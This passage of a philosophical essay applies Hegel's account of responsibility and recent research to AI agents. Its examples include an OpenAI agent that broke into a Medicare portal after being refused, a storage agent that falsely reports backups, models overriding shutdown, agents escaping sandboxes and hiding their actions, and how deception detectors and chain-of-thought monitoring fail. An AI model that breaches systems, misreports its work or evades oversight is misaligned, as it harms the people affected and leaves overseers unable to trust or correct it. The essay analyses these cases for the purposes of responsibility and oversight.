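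In §116 Hegel discusses damage that a person's belongings cause. He concedes that the damage isn't her doing, but he thinks it falls to her "more or less", because the things are hers even if she can't fully control them. The English translation has "my fault", but Hegel's word is *Last*, which means a burden or charge. Laitinen and Sandis mention a dog that bites someone, a brick that falls from a wall and a factory whose sausages contain salmonella. The dog's owner may have been careless. The factory's owner may have taken every precaution and still have to compensate the people who fell ill.

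Hegel illustrates the right of knowledge in §117 with Oedipus, who didn't know that the stranger he killed in a quarrel was his father. Oedipus can be held responsible for killing a man, but not for parricide.

An act goes on having effects after the agent has finished. In §118, Hegel holds her responsible for the effects that belong to the nature of the act but not for those that chance adds, though he admits that the boundary between them is indeterminate. He also endorses the proverb that a flung stone is the devil's, meaning that whoever throws it can't decide where it will land.

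In §119, Hegel uses the example of an arsonist to show how an effect can belong to an act. The arsonist sets fire to one piece of wood, and the whole building burns down. Like Levine's arsonist, he can't disown the larger fire, since he should have expected it to spread. Similarly, a murderer can't claim that he only meant to injure a piece of flesh. People who think about what they are doing act under general descriptions such as "burning down a house", and Hegel calls this general side of a purpose the "intention" (*Absicht*).

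In §120, Hegel gives agents a *right of intention*, under which others may hold the general character of an act against someone only if she knew it. He pairs this with a *right of objectivity*, which lets others treat the act as something she knew and willed as a thinking agent, even if she didn't stop to think. He makes exceptions for children and people with severe mental illness, whose responsibility he regards as reduced or absent.

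### What someone should have known

Suppose the arsonist never thought about the rest of the building. The right of knowledge makes him responsible only for the one piece of wood he had in mind, but the right of objectivity makes him responsible for the whole building. Laitinen and Sandis think Hegel appears to contradict himself here, and they reject five ways of resolving the contradiction. One is to say that the arsonist merely caused the larger fire, but Hegel holds him accountable for it. Another is to stretch the arsonist's "purpose" to cover whatever he should have foreseen, but a person can hardly have as his purpose something that never occurred to him. Mark Alznauer suggests that Hegel wants modern people to accept responsibility for everything in their deeds, as the heroes of Greek tragedy did. Laitinen and Sandis reply that Hegel thought the heroes did so because they hadn't yet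 learned to distinguish a deed from an action.

In their own solution, agents have a right to be judged by what they knew, but other rights can override it. In one version, the different rights correspond to different kinds of guilt, much as courts distinguish murder from manslaughter. In the other, the right of objectivity belongs to other people and to institutions, who may criticise the agent for not having thought. In both versions, the thoughtless arsonist is guilty, but of less than a man who wanted the house to burn. This seems right. It also means that "was she responsible?" is too crude a question about the employee, because she may be responsible for what she should have known about the AI agent without being responsible for intending the loss.

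Interpreters also disagree about how far a deed extends. Many take it to be any change the agent causes. Han-Pile (2025), in *‘I suffered my deeds more than I acted them’*, objects that the sun would then perform a deed whenever it melted the snow. If someone had pushed Oedipus in front of his father's horses and the chariot had overturned, Oedipus would have caused his father's death without exercising any agency. She concludes that a deed in Greek tragedy must aim at something, but that it includes everything the agent brings about in pursuing that aim, however unforeseeable. On this reading, Oedipus's deed includes the parricide. Han-Pile thinks he is right to answer for it, and that his only mistake is to consider himself ethically guilty. She borrows the legal philosopher Tony Honoré's idea of *outcome responsibility*, which is liability for results that implies no fault.

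Battistoni sets a narrower limit. She follows the German jurist Karl Larenz, who argued in 1927 that a deed is what others can trace back to the agent's will, including consequences the agent could have known about. This covers negligence, because a careless person could have known better and is at fault for not knowing. It seems to exclude Oedipus's parricide, because he had no way of discovering in time that the man he killed was his father. Larenz separately explains the damage that belongings cause as events within the sphere of the owner's will.

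For a company that runs an AI agent, the two readings differ only if nobody could have foreseen the harm. If Han-Pile's reading applies outside Greek tragedy, the harm is part of what the company did, although nobody is to blame for it. On Battistoni's reading, the harm isn't the company's deed, but the company may still have to answer for it as the owner.

### The responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that some machines cause harm for which nobody can fairly take responsibility. His argument, with a step about the machine made explicit, runs roughly as follows:

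1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if she could sufficiently foresee and control it.
2. Nobody can sufficiently foresee and control what a machine does if it has learned its behaviour instead of following rules that its makers wrote.
3. It is therefore unfair to hold the makers or operators responsible for that behaviour.
4. The machine cannot be responsible either.
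5. So nobody is responsible for some of the harm that such machines cause.

Philosophers call this a *responsibility gap*. Robert Sparrow defended the fourth step in a 2007 article on autonomous weapons. He argued that we can hold something responsible only if we can punish it, and that we cannot punish a machine because it cannot suffer.

*Confounding Complexity of Machine Action* (Sætra, 2021) rejects the second premise. Sætra discusses AlphaGo, a program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 with moves its developers could not have foreseen. He thinks the moves were unpredictable only in practice, because a being with greater mental powers could have worked them out. That may be true, but it doesn't help an engineer who lacks those powers. His argument about incentives is better. If unpredictability excused designers, they would have a reason to make their machines less predictable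 and to take bigger risks, since other people would bear the harm. Sætra prefers an idea from Thomas Hobbes, who held that one party can perform an act that another owns, as when a representative acts for the person who authorised him. A machine could then perform an act that a human owns. The argument about incentives shows that it would be useful to hold designers responsible, but Matthias's first premise is about whether it would be fair.

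Hegel's rules offer a reason to reject that premise. The arsonist can't predict which beam will burn first, and he loses control of the fire soon after lighting it. He is still responsible for burning down the house, because he could have known what sort of thing would happen. Likewise, the company's responsibility doesn't depend on predicting which files its storage agent would delete. Anyone who lets a program delete files unsupervised to shrink a collection should expect it sooner or later to delete something people need. When belongings cause damage, Hegel doesn't require foresight, although the owner then has to put things right and isn't necessarily to blame.

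Part of the gap remains. Suppose the company had never let the agent delete anything, but the agent had written to the client, posing as a manager, and persuaded it to delete its own records. If no system had ever done anything similar, the company could hardly have foreseen this, and no person would be at fault. The company would still owe the client help and perhaps money. But the client might also want someone punished, and nobody would deserve it. The philosopher John Danaher calls this a *retribution gap*. It gets smaller as people learn what AI agents do. Now that Mythos 5 has used fake identities in a test, companies will find it harder to claim that they had no reason to expect deception.

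### Who answers for the records

How Hegel's rules apply to the employee depends on what she knew. If she typed her request into an approved tool that her company described as removing duplicates, she had little reason to expect trouble. If she gave the agent permission to delete anything in a directory she knew held the only copies of the client's records, she resembles the arsonist.

Her company chose the tool and let it run overnight. The managers who arranged this could have asked what would happen if the agent misclassified a file, and they could have kept backups. If they didn't, the company should have foreseen the loss. If they did, but a freak accident destroyed the backups too, the company is more like the careful sausage maker, who did nothing wrong but still has to deal with the consequences.

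The developer usually knows more about the model's tendencies than its customers do. If its tests had shown the model deleting files without checking for other copies, and it sold the model without a warning, then the developer should have foreseen losses of this kind, even though it had never heard of this client. The developer also has more control than someone who has sold a dog, because it can retrain the model or stop offering it.

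That leaves the system. Laitinen and Sandis explain that for Hegel, newborn babies and animals can cause harm but cannot be accountable for it. According to Battistoni, Alznauer holds that even responsibility for deeds depends on being a legal person with rights and duties. The storage agent has no such rights or duties, so under these rules it counts as something that somebody owns or runs. If Altehenger and colleagues are right about ill will, it might also deserve a negative moral judgement, but it would have nothing to compensate the client with.

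These rules don't determine how the company and the developer should share the cost. Hegel had in mind an owner and his property, not a model that one firm trains, another runs and an employee instructs. His phrase "more or less" also gives little help to a court that has to set an amount. Nor do the rules assign the choice of these particular files to anyone. The people involved may have made a loss likely, but none of them chose to delete medical records. Their position is similar to that of a dog's owner, who is responsible for a bite he didn't inflict himself.

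### The breach of the Medicare portal

In 2026, while testing an unreleased agent, OpenAI asked it to research public spending on medicine. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the Australian government released in November, to reconstruct what happened. Early on 19 June, Australian time, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one health body. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password. It read parts of internal files, obtained a list of files and created a small test file. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

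Nobody noticed the breach at the time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, during a review of billions of past runs. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tips from the public. Staff there found the email almost 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it after nine days.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach on 24 September. OpenAI responded that "our models took actions we did not intend", as Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reported. In Hegel's terms, OpenAI was appealing to the right of intention. Its statement may well be true, but it doesn't settle whether OpenAI should have foreseen what happened. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and the company had sent it onto the internet to find answers. Anyone who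 thought about it would have expected some websites to refuse it data. Whether OpenAI should also have expected a break-in depends on what earlier tests had shown by June. Even if they had shown no sign of one, OpenAI owned the agent, so the burden of dealing with the breach fell on the company under §116.

Responsibility for the late notice is simpler to assign. For at least 29 days, people at OpenAI knew about the breach and didn't tell the Australian government. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had thought of the breach as a technical situation and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. These are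 people's reasons for what people did, so there is no responsibility gap here, however unpredictable the agent was.

Hegel defines a deed as an alteration, which fits a delay rather badly, since someone who keeps quiet alters nothing. Laitinen and Sandis notice this problem with omissions and suggest that Hegel could treat them the way he treats damage caused by a person's belongings, which she can be responsible for even though it isn't strictly her deed.

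The Australian government also bore some responsibility. Albanese complained that it took until 10 September "before there was any notification at all", but the nine-day delay after that was largely his own government's. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that he accepted that the investigation should examine why the government's systems had failed to detect the breach. Services Australia was running an old portal with a serious flaw, and it owed the public some care over what was in it. This doesn't reduce OpenAI's responsibility for sending out the agent that found the flaw.

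### Owning a deed that nobody intended

On 6 October Kwon appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that he opened with an apology and said the company should have handled its responsibilities better. He also said the breach should not have happened.

OpenAI accepted responsibility for the breach but didn't recover it as its own deed in Pippin's sense, because it didn't stand behind the breach as something it had reason to do. Han-Pile's account of outcome responsibility fits this better than Pippin's account of recovery, since the company accepted the results of a project that went further than it intended. Kwon's apology for the delay also admitted a fault. The difference between accepting results and admitting fault matters in practice because a company that has merely had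 bad luck owes repairs, while one that has been careless also has to change how it works.

Kwon said OpenAI now monitors models in training while its tests run, with an alarm if they misuse the internet, and will notify a website's owners even before it fully understands what happened. KBC reports that OpenAI told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. These steps are better evidence than the apology that the company had accepted the criticism, although it also had an obvious reason to impress a committee considering new laws.

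OpenAI's responsibility for the breach didn't depend on the public response. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the breach "might not have been discovered" if the company hadn't emailed Services Australia. If it had kept quiet and nobody had found out, there would have been no uptake, but OpenAI would have been just as answerable for its agent and more so for its silence. Australians needed to know about the breach to *hold* the company responsible by demanding explanations, judging whether the answers were good enough and watching what the company did next.

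### When the wrong party takes the blame

Public responses can also direct blame at something that cannot answer for it. Albanese said the agent "didn't accept 'no' for an answer". The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said it had chosen to "scale the fence" after the portal blocked its access to certain information. These descriptions may be fair, but they make the agent sound like a burglar, whom people would normally blame. In the experiment about the hacked bank accounts, participants likewise blamed the AI system more than its user.

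An AI agent that is blamed cannot pay compensation or lose its job, and the people who ran it without the usual safeguards may escape attention. Han-Pile quotes Hegel's complaint that modern action is so complicated that everyone relies on everyone else and "shuffles guilt off himself so far as possible". An AI agent makes this easier because it will never object to being blamed. In the Medicare case, the ministers didn't let this happen, and Albanese directed his anger at OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman.

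People may also blame whoever was nearest. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a *moral crumple zone*. A car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. In a badly arranged automated system, Elish argues, the human operator protects the technology and the organisations behind it by absorbing the blame, even though she had little control over what went wrong. Suppose the storage company requires the employee to approve every deletion. The agent shows her a list of five thousand file names, and she clicks "approve". The company can then say that a human made the decision. But she couldn't have learned from the list that some of these files were the only copies, so both the right of knowledge and the right of intention count in her favour.

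Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, call arrangements in which responsibility disappears "ethics sinks". They trace these sinks to decisions about how to design the technology and the institution that uses it, and deny that AI makes them inevitable. For government offices, they recommend keeping clear lines of accountability between people and making sure that those who work with an AI system can check that it is functioning correctly. At the storage company, this would mean showing the employee which files had no other copy and giving her the time and authority to refuse. A manager who sets up an approval step that nobody could carry out properly should foresee the result, as the arsonist should.

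### Law that needs no machine intention

Courts can often decide who must pay without deciding whether an AI system intended anything. The law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin describe AI programs as risky agents without intentions. They argue that a company might escape liability by delegating a task to such a program, because many legal rules make liability depend on intent. They propose that the law either ascribe intentions to programs or hold their conduct to objective standards such as reasonable care, and that the people and companies that make and use the programs bear the responsibility. The law already treats people similarly, since a driver who did his incompetent best is still liable for the crash. This is close to Hegel's right of objectivity, but Hegel applied it to agents who could have thought about what they were doing, and Ayres and Balkin's standards don't require programs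 to be able to think.

The European Union's new product liability directive (2024/2853) treats software as a product and makes its manufacturer liable when a defect in it causes certain kinds of harm. Liability doesn't depend on whether anyone was at fault or on what the software was trying to do. An injured person has to show the defect, the damage and the link between them, although courts can presume some of this when the evidence is too technical. Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers products that companies place on the market after that date.

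The directive would still not help everyone in the storage case. It compensates only individuals, and it excludes the loss of data used for professional purposes. A clinic that lost its patients' files would therefore have to rely on its contract or on other law. A patient might have a claim if a defect in the software destroyed the record of her allergy and a doctor then gave her the wrong drug. Manufacturers also have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a member state has excluded that defence. Where the defence applies, the injured person has to bear the loss, so the directive does not close the part of Matthias's gap that Hegel's rules leave open.

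Criminal law relies more on intention, but a company's intention need not be a machine's. Under Australia's federal Criminal Code, a company can count as having intended an offence if its board authorised the conduct, or if its corporate culture encouraged or tolerated it. Prosecutors would probably have struggled to apply this to the Medicare breach. The offence of unauthorised access to restricted data requires that someone meant to cause the access and knew it was unauthorised, and OpenAI says it learned of the breach only in August.

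Marles said in September that the incident raised questions about whether someone had broken the law, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* states that the agent broke no current law. It also reports that the police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, but that doesn't show that no crime occurred.

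On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the incident. The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had acknowledged that reporting such breaches was up to them. The government plans to introduce a law in 2027 that would make reporting compulsory. It is also considering a criminal offence of "failure to prevent". According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), liability would depend on whether the company had taken reasonable steps, not on what the machine intended. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that nobody should be able to argue that they didn't know the computer was loaded, in effect calling for criminal law to enforce Hegel's right of objectivity.

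How the government drafts the offence will matter. Britain's Bribery Act of 2010 punishes companies that fail to prevent bribery, but prosecutors have to show that someone associated with the company committed bribery. If Australia copied that structure, prosecutors might have to show that the AI agent had committed an offence, and a court would again have to ask what the agent knew and intended. The law could avoid this by listing the events that companies must prevent, such as an agent entering a computer system without permission. Whether a company had taken reasonable steps would then depend partly on what it knew, or could have found out, about how its agents behave when a website refuses them.

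## What overseers need to know about a system's intentions

A company can learn how its agents behave when a website refuses them only by testing them beforehand or watching them at work. Suppose an engineer at the storage company is watching an agent that has listed the largest files, obtained permission to delete them and opened the directory that holds the client's medical records. She can stop it immediately, but if it is only deleting duplicates, stopping it would waste a night's work. She wants to know what it is about to do and why.

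If the strongest version of Pippin's thesis is true, there may be nothing yet for her to know:

1. Overseers need to know what a system intends before it has finished acting, because afterwards they can't prevent the harm.
2. On the content reading, there is no complete fact about what an agent intends until it has acted and others have responded.
3. So when overseers need to know what a system intends, there is no complete fact for them to find.

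Someone who accepts the content reading might conclude that overseers should stop asking about intentions. Anyone who finds this absurd can reject the second premise instead, and the engineer's case favours doing so. If she stops the agent, the records survive and there is no deletion for anyone to respond to. Yet she may have been right that the agent was about to delete them. A defender could reply that the unfinished run is already a deed and that stopping it is a form of uptake. But then the engineer would help make her suspicion true by acting on it, and she could hardly be wrong about what she had prevented.

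### A deception nobody discovers

Suppose the agent has instructions to back up every file before deleting it. It skips the backups, registers that it has skipped them, and reports that every file has a backup. The manager believes the report. Nobody ever asks for the deleted files, and the company wipes its logs after a year, so nobody ever finds out that the report was false. In another office, a second copy of the agent sends an identical report. This copy ran the backup program, which failed but returned a message that the backups were complete.

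The first copy deceived its manager and the second made a mistake. Both managers responded with trust, so their uptake can't distinguish the deception from the mistake. If actual uptake fixed the content of an intention, both copies would have intended to report honestly, and a lie that fooled everyone forever would not be a lie. The content reading would then fail in the cases overseers fear most.

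Deception is also a problem for the success reading, since a liar succeeds only if others *don't* see her intention as she does. Lying, like Thandi's power cut, suggests that this reading applies only to deeds that other people are supposed to understand.

Pippin accepts that most intentions are already definite before the deed. If the same is true of the storage agent, the engineer can usually find a definite intention at one in the morning, and the argument applies only to half-formed intentions. Even when the intention is half-formed, she could discover that the agent hasn't yet settled on which files to delete, and what would determine its choice. This answer is satisfactory for her, but it gives up the content reading wherever an intention is already formed.

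Pippin also says that a hypocrite's hidden attitude must show in some of what he does. That is more plausible for a person who will go on acting for decades than for a copy of an AI model that runs for one night. Overseers could put another copy of the model in a similar situation, but they would need some reason to suspect the first one.

Idealised uptake gives the right verdict on the false report. But as in Thandi's case, well-informed interpreters would be relying on something that was already true. Here, they would be relying on what the first copy had registered when it wrote the report.

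### What the system would do

The engineer could also stop using the word "intention". At one in the morning, there is already a fact about whether the agent will delete the records unless she intervenes, and about whether it would leave them alone if the directory were labelled "only copy". These facts about its dispositions don't depend on how anyone interprets the deed. The copy that lied also had dispositions, although nobody investigated them.

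This reply removes the threat to oversight, regardless of who is right about intentions. But overseers would still have a use for the idea of an aim. The engineer can test the agent on twenty directories, but not on every directory it will encounter. "It deletes duplicates" and "it deletes whatever lowers the bill" might both fit what the agent does in all twenty but imply different behavior in the next one. To predict what the agent will do there, she needs to know which description is right.

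Some dispositions also have nothing to do with aims. A program with a bug might delete every file whose name contains an accent. If the engineer renames the files, the deletions stop. But if an agent is trying to lower a bill and the engineer protects one directory, it may look for savings in another. Overseers can therefore test whether a system finds new ways of reaching the same result when one is blocked.

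### Making intention testable

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers one such definition of intention. Roughly, an agent intended an action to cause an outcome if another action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to lead to the same outcome. For example, Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them.

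Suppose the storage agent can read a file containing a rule for spotting duplicates. The agent gains 5 from the rule and loses 1 by reading the file. Opening the file also sets off an alarm, to which the agent is indifferent.

| | Value of reading the file | Value of leaving it alone |
|---|---|---|
| As things are | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0 |
| The agent gets the rule either way | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 |
| The alarm goes off either way | 5 − 1 = 4 | 0 |

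As things are, the agent does better by reading the file. If it were going to get the rule anyway, it would do better not to read the file, so it intended to get the rule. If the alarm were going to go off anyway, the agent would still have the same reason to read the file, so it didn't intend to set off the alarm, even if it knew that it would.

The full definition covers agents with several reasons. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help people, impress her friends and pay less tax, and none of these benefits alone would persuade her. Ward and colleagues therefore look for the smallest set of outcomes that, if guaranteed together, would remove her reason to give. That set includes all three benefits but not the charity's newsletter, which she also receives.

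On this definition, an agent's intentions depend on its beliefs. Ward and colleagues discuss Louis, who is driving to his uncle's house to kill him. He is so nervous that he loses control of the car and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis didn't intend to run over his uncle, because he didn't know who the pedestrian was. Davidson's climber is a harder case because he knows who is on the rope. The definition applies to decisions, so someone would first have to establish that he decided to loosen his grip.

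The definition also counts the means to an end as intended. If a robot has to fetch coffee and can do so only by stopping people from switching it off, it intends to stop them. AI safety researchers worry about such intermediate goals because a system might adopt a dangerous one to complete a harmless task.

The definition doesn't require the agent to succeed or anyone to respond, so the engineer's question has an answer at one in the morning, provided the agent has beliefs and preferences of the right kind. But the definition excludes foreseen side effects, which she also cares about. Ward and colleagues consider a man who burns down his garage for the insurance money, knowing that the fire will destroy his neighbour's car. He doesn't intend to destroy the car. Likewise, a storage agent that knowingly deletes the only copies of medical records to save money doesn't intend to destroy the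 client's records. Overseers need to know about harm that a system is willing to cause as well as harm that it aims at.

### Changing the outcome and watching the agent

Because nobody can simply look up what a modern AI system believes or values, Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test in which researchers guarantee an outcome and see whether the agent changes what it does.

They apply it to earlier experiments with CoinRun, a video game in which the player has to reach a coin. One agent trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right, and it learned to get there reliably. When researchers put a coin directly in front of it, it ignored the coin and kept running to the end. Getting the coin wasn't a sufficient reason for what it did. Another agent, which had trained with coins in many different places, changed course. Anyone who watched only the first agent's training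 could reasonably have thought it was after the coin, because all of its deeds fitted that interpretation, and more spectators would not have revealed the mistake.

Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, a language model that OpenAI released in 2023. They instructed it to get a user to say "banana", and it began by hinting at a long, yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but kept trying when the user mentioned an apple. This is what one would expect of a system that was trying to get the user to say "banana".

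In another trial, a user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, and it did. When the user added that he already knew how to make C-4, it refused. Guaranteeing the user's knowledge changed GPT-4's behaviour, so under the test it had intended to teach him how to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Alternatively, it may have recognised their purpose from the start but given more weight to avoiding harm once he named it. The test can't distinguish these explanations, because the added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and drew attention to the explosive.

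This problem will often arise with language models, since changing their circumstances usually means changing the text they receive. Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test matches their original definition only for an agent that responds optimally to every change in its environment and changes its behaviour only when it benefits. They accept that it is unclear how far language models meet these conditions.

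### Two kinds of score

A second approach compares what an agent did with the best and worst it could have done. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, consider a self-driving car that hits a pedestrian. They calculate the probability *P* of a collision given how the car's program drives. They also calculate the highest probability that any program could have produced, *P*max, and the lowest, *P*min, leaving out unreasonable programs such as one that stops on an empty road. The *intention quotient* is then:

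intention quotient = (*P* − *P*min) / (*P*max − *P*min)

A quotient of 1 means that the car drove as if it were trying to hit the pedestrian, and 0 means that it did as much as it could to avoid him. If the most destructive storage agent would have deleted the records with probability 0.9, the most careful with 0.1, and the actual one with 0.7, the actual agent's quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 0.75. The denominator is the *scope of agency*. When it is small, the agent had little influence over the outcome, so a high quotient is weak evidence.

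Cano Córdoba and colleagues simulated an accident on a slippery road where a parked truck hid the pedestrian. The car's quotient was 0.73, but its scope of agency was only 0.18, so they varied the scene, for example by removing the truck or making the road less slippery. Over 21 scenarios, including the original, the average quotient was 0.84 and the average scope reached 0.5. Both met the thresholds they had set for evidence that the car was trying to hit the pedestrian. In a comparison of three programs, one ended with a quotient of 0.14, and the result for another was still undecided after 100 scenarios, with a quotient of 0.53.

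Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, recommends the measure for working out responsibility after a system has caused harm. But as he and his colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't account for what the agent believed. A storage agent that mistook the records for duplicates could score as high as one that knew what they were. The quotient also doesn't separate aims from side effects. An agent that deletes everything it can, purely to save money, will also score near the maximum for deleting medical records. The method also requires an accurate model of the agent's surroundings. The model for the car needed about 120,000 states to describe a short stretch of road, and nobody has a comparable model of everything an agent might meet on the internet.

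Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, measure how far a system behaves like something with intentions at all. Their Functional Intentionality Test gives it a score from 0 to 4 on each of five dimensions:

- *purpose*, or behaviour organised around a stable objective;
- *foresight*, or anticipating later consequences;
- *volition*, or starting things without a prompt;
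- *temporal commitment*, or keeping to a plan through interruptions;
- *coherence*, or fitting its steps to its ends and its explanations.

The average places the system on one of five levels, the highest of which begins at 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari want closer supervision for systems at higher levels. For a hypothetical system that drafts contracts and scores about 3, they suggest that a lawyer should approve the most important clauses. They also think developers can deliberately lower a system's score, for example by giving it less memory.

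The storage company could use such a score to decide how closely to watch its agent, but it wouldn't learn what the agent intended. An agent that patiently removes duplicates and one that patiently removes whatever costs money could both score 3.5. The average can also hide a dangerous combination of scores. A system that scores 0 on foresight and 4 on everything else averages 3.2, which puts it on the same level as the contract drafter even though it anticipates nothing. Chiappetta and Mahari say that nobody has yet validated the test, and that a system might merely simulate these qualities during evaluation.

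### Knowing a deception when you see one

Overseers would like a *deception detector*, a method that warns them when a model is trying to mislead them. To check that a detector works, researchers need cases in which they already know whether the model was being deceptive. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't yet have enough such cases.

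Misleading behaviour may be only a habit. Suppose a dog whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. It may have wanted its owner to believe something false, or it may have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, habit is the better explanation. Similarly, researchers can train a model to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice, but the model may have no interest in what Alice believes.

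A model may also be playing a part. In one scenario from MASK, a set of honesty tests, the model is cast as a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether they are safe after a security breach. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, and narrated its own rigid posture and steady voice as if writing fiction. The test would count this answer as dishonest, but an actor who speaks false lines isn't lying to the audience. When Smith and colleagues asked models whether they would expect such prompts in real use, the larger and newer ones mostly called them implausible.

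Finally, a prompt can change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning, and dropped the claim only when they pressed it with strong evidence or unusual prompts. They think the instruction had changed Gemini's belief about what it was, in which case its claim was false but honest.

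These problems are worse for language models than for animals. We know roughly what a dog wants, so we can often work out what it believes from what it does. With a language model, we are uncertain about both its beliefs and its goals, and many combinations of the two explain the same act, as in the storage case.

Smith and colleagues also doubt that there is always a precise fact to find. Someone who has left his keycard at home believes it is at home, but there may be no answer to whether he believes it is on the bed or in a coat pocket. Intentions can be indefinite in the same way, as Anna's was before Saturday. If the storage agent has never encountered a case that separates "remove duplicates" from "remove files that look like duplicates", overseers will learn more by testing it on such a case than by agreeing on how to describe its intention.

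In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) warn that researchers can themselves be a source of error in judging an AI system's intentions. They compare studies of AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of goals that developers didn't want, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee called Washoe signed "water bird" when she first saw a swan, and many researchers thought that apes were about to master language. The psychologist Herb Terrace then recorded every exchange between a chimpanzee called Nim and his trainers, and found that the trainers had been unconsciously cueing the signs they hoped to see. Some of the people most impressed by the apes were those who knew them best, so familiarity alone doesn't make someone a good interpreter.

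Summerfield and colleagues accept that AI systems might scheme, but object that much of the evidence is anecdotal, that studies often lack controls and a clear theory of what would count as scheming, and that researchers describe the results in exaggerated terms. In one study, a model gave wrong answers to dangerous questions after researchers told it to, which may show only that models follow instructions. In another, researchers told a model both to finish some maths problems and to shut down, and it sometimes overrode the shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues suggest trying the same kind of conflict with a harmless story, such as telling a model to recommend one dessert but also that another is better. If the model wavered between the two, nobody would take that as evidence that it threatened humanity.

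Evidence from 2026 partly answers the complaint about contrived scenarios. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems, has documented 44 incidents involving agents from major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. The agents broke out of restricted environments, invented results or tried to hide what they had done. These incidents are more worrying than a model's behaviour in a scenario that a researcher wrote for it, but they still need interpreting. METR (2026) grades incidents partly by how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond what the user wanted, so anyone applying the scale has to establish what the agent knew.

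### Whether the written reasons are the real ones

A model's chain of thought seems an obvious place to look for its intentions. Smith and colleagues accept that a model's plain statement of an intention to deceive is usually good evidence. They also accept that the models of 2025 were much less capable when they couldn't write out their reasoning, so a long and complicated plot would probably have left some trace in the text. They expect the chain of thought to become less reliable as evidence as models learn to do more without writing it down. Testing a deception detector is also difficult if every known example of deception contains a written confession, because the detector may learn to recognise confessions and miss other deception.

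Researchers have tested whether a model's chain of thought gives its real reasons. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a note saying what someone else answered. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint probably influenced it. They then check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. This is the same kind of test as asking whether Mary would have eaten the asparagus if it had been unhealthy.

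Summerfield and colleagues describe the results inconsistently. In one passage, they report that the chain of thought acknowledged the hint in only 20–30% of cases. In another, they say it *failed* to do so in about 20–30%. If the first figure is right, the chain of thought is a very poor guide to what influenced the answer. If the second is right, it is a fairly good guide, but someone who relied on it alone would still miss the hint's influence in at least one case out of five.

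Some researchers have treated these omissions as attempts to deceive. Summerfield and colleagues reply that nobody knows how often to expect such omissions by chance, because the relation between the written text and the process that produces the answer is in dispute. Clara left her envy out of her account of the toast without lying to her friend, and a model may likewise leave out a hint without concealing it. But the omission still matters to an overseer who uses the text to predict what the model will do next.

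These experiments use short questions with known answers, so they don't show how often an agent working overnight omits its reasons for deleting a file. Smith and colleagues also warn that if developers reward or penalise a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, it may learn to obscure its reasoning. An overseer therefore needs to know how the developer trained the model as well as what the model wrote.

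### What an agent's own account is worth

Pippin's advice to check what an agent says it intends against what else it does is useful here, even if his strongest thesis is wrong. The engineer should treat the line about old duplicates as evidence that the agent's handling of the files can support or undermine.

The same caution applies to confessions. Smith and colleagues describe a test in which a user told Gemma, one of Google's smaller models, that a correct answer would help him make a biological weapon, and demanded a single letter in reply. Gemma gave a wrong answer, then added that it was deliberately trying to disrupt his plan. An agent that wanted the user to believe the wrong answer would hardly have announced this, even though the statement is an admission of deceit when read alone. Smith and colleagues think Gemma was more likely looking for a compromise between refusing and following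 the instruction.

Pippin allows that a person may still be the best person to ask about her own intentions. Overseers can't assume this about a model, but they can measure how often it does what it says it will. They could run the storage agent a thousand times and count how often it backs up a file after writing that it will. Nobody could test Anna's promises to help her friends that thoroughly. A good record would give the agent's statements some authority, at least for similar tasks under similar conditions.

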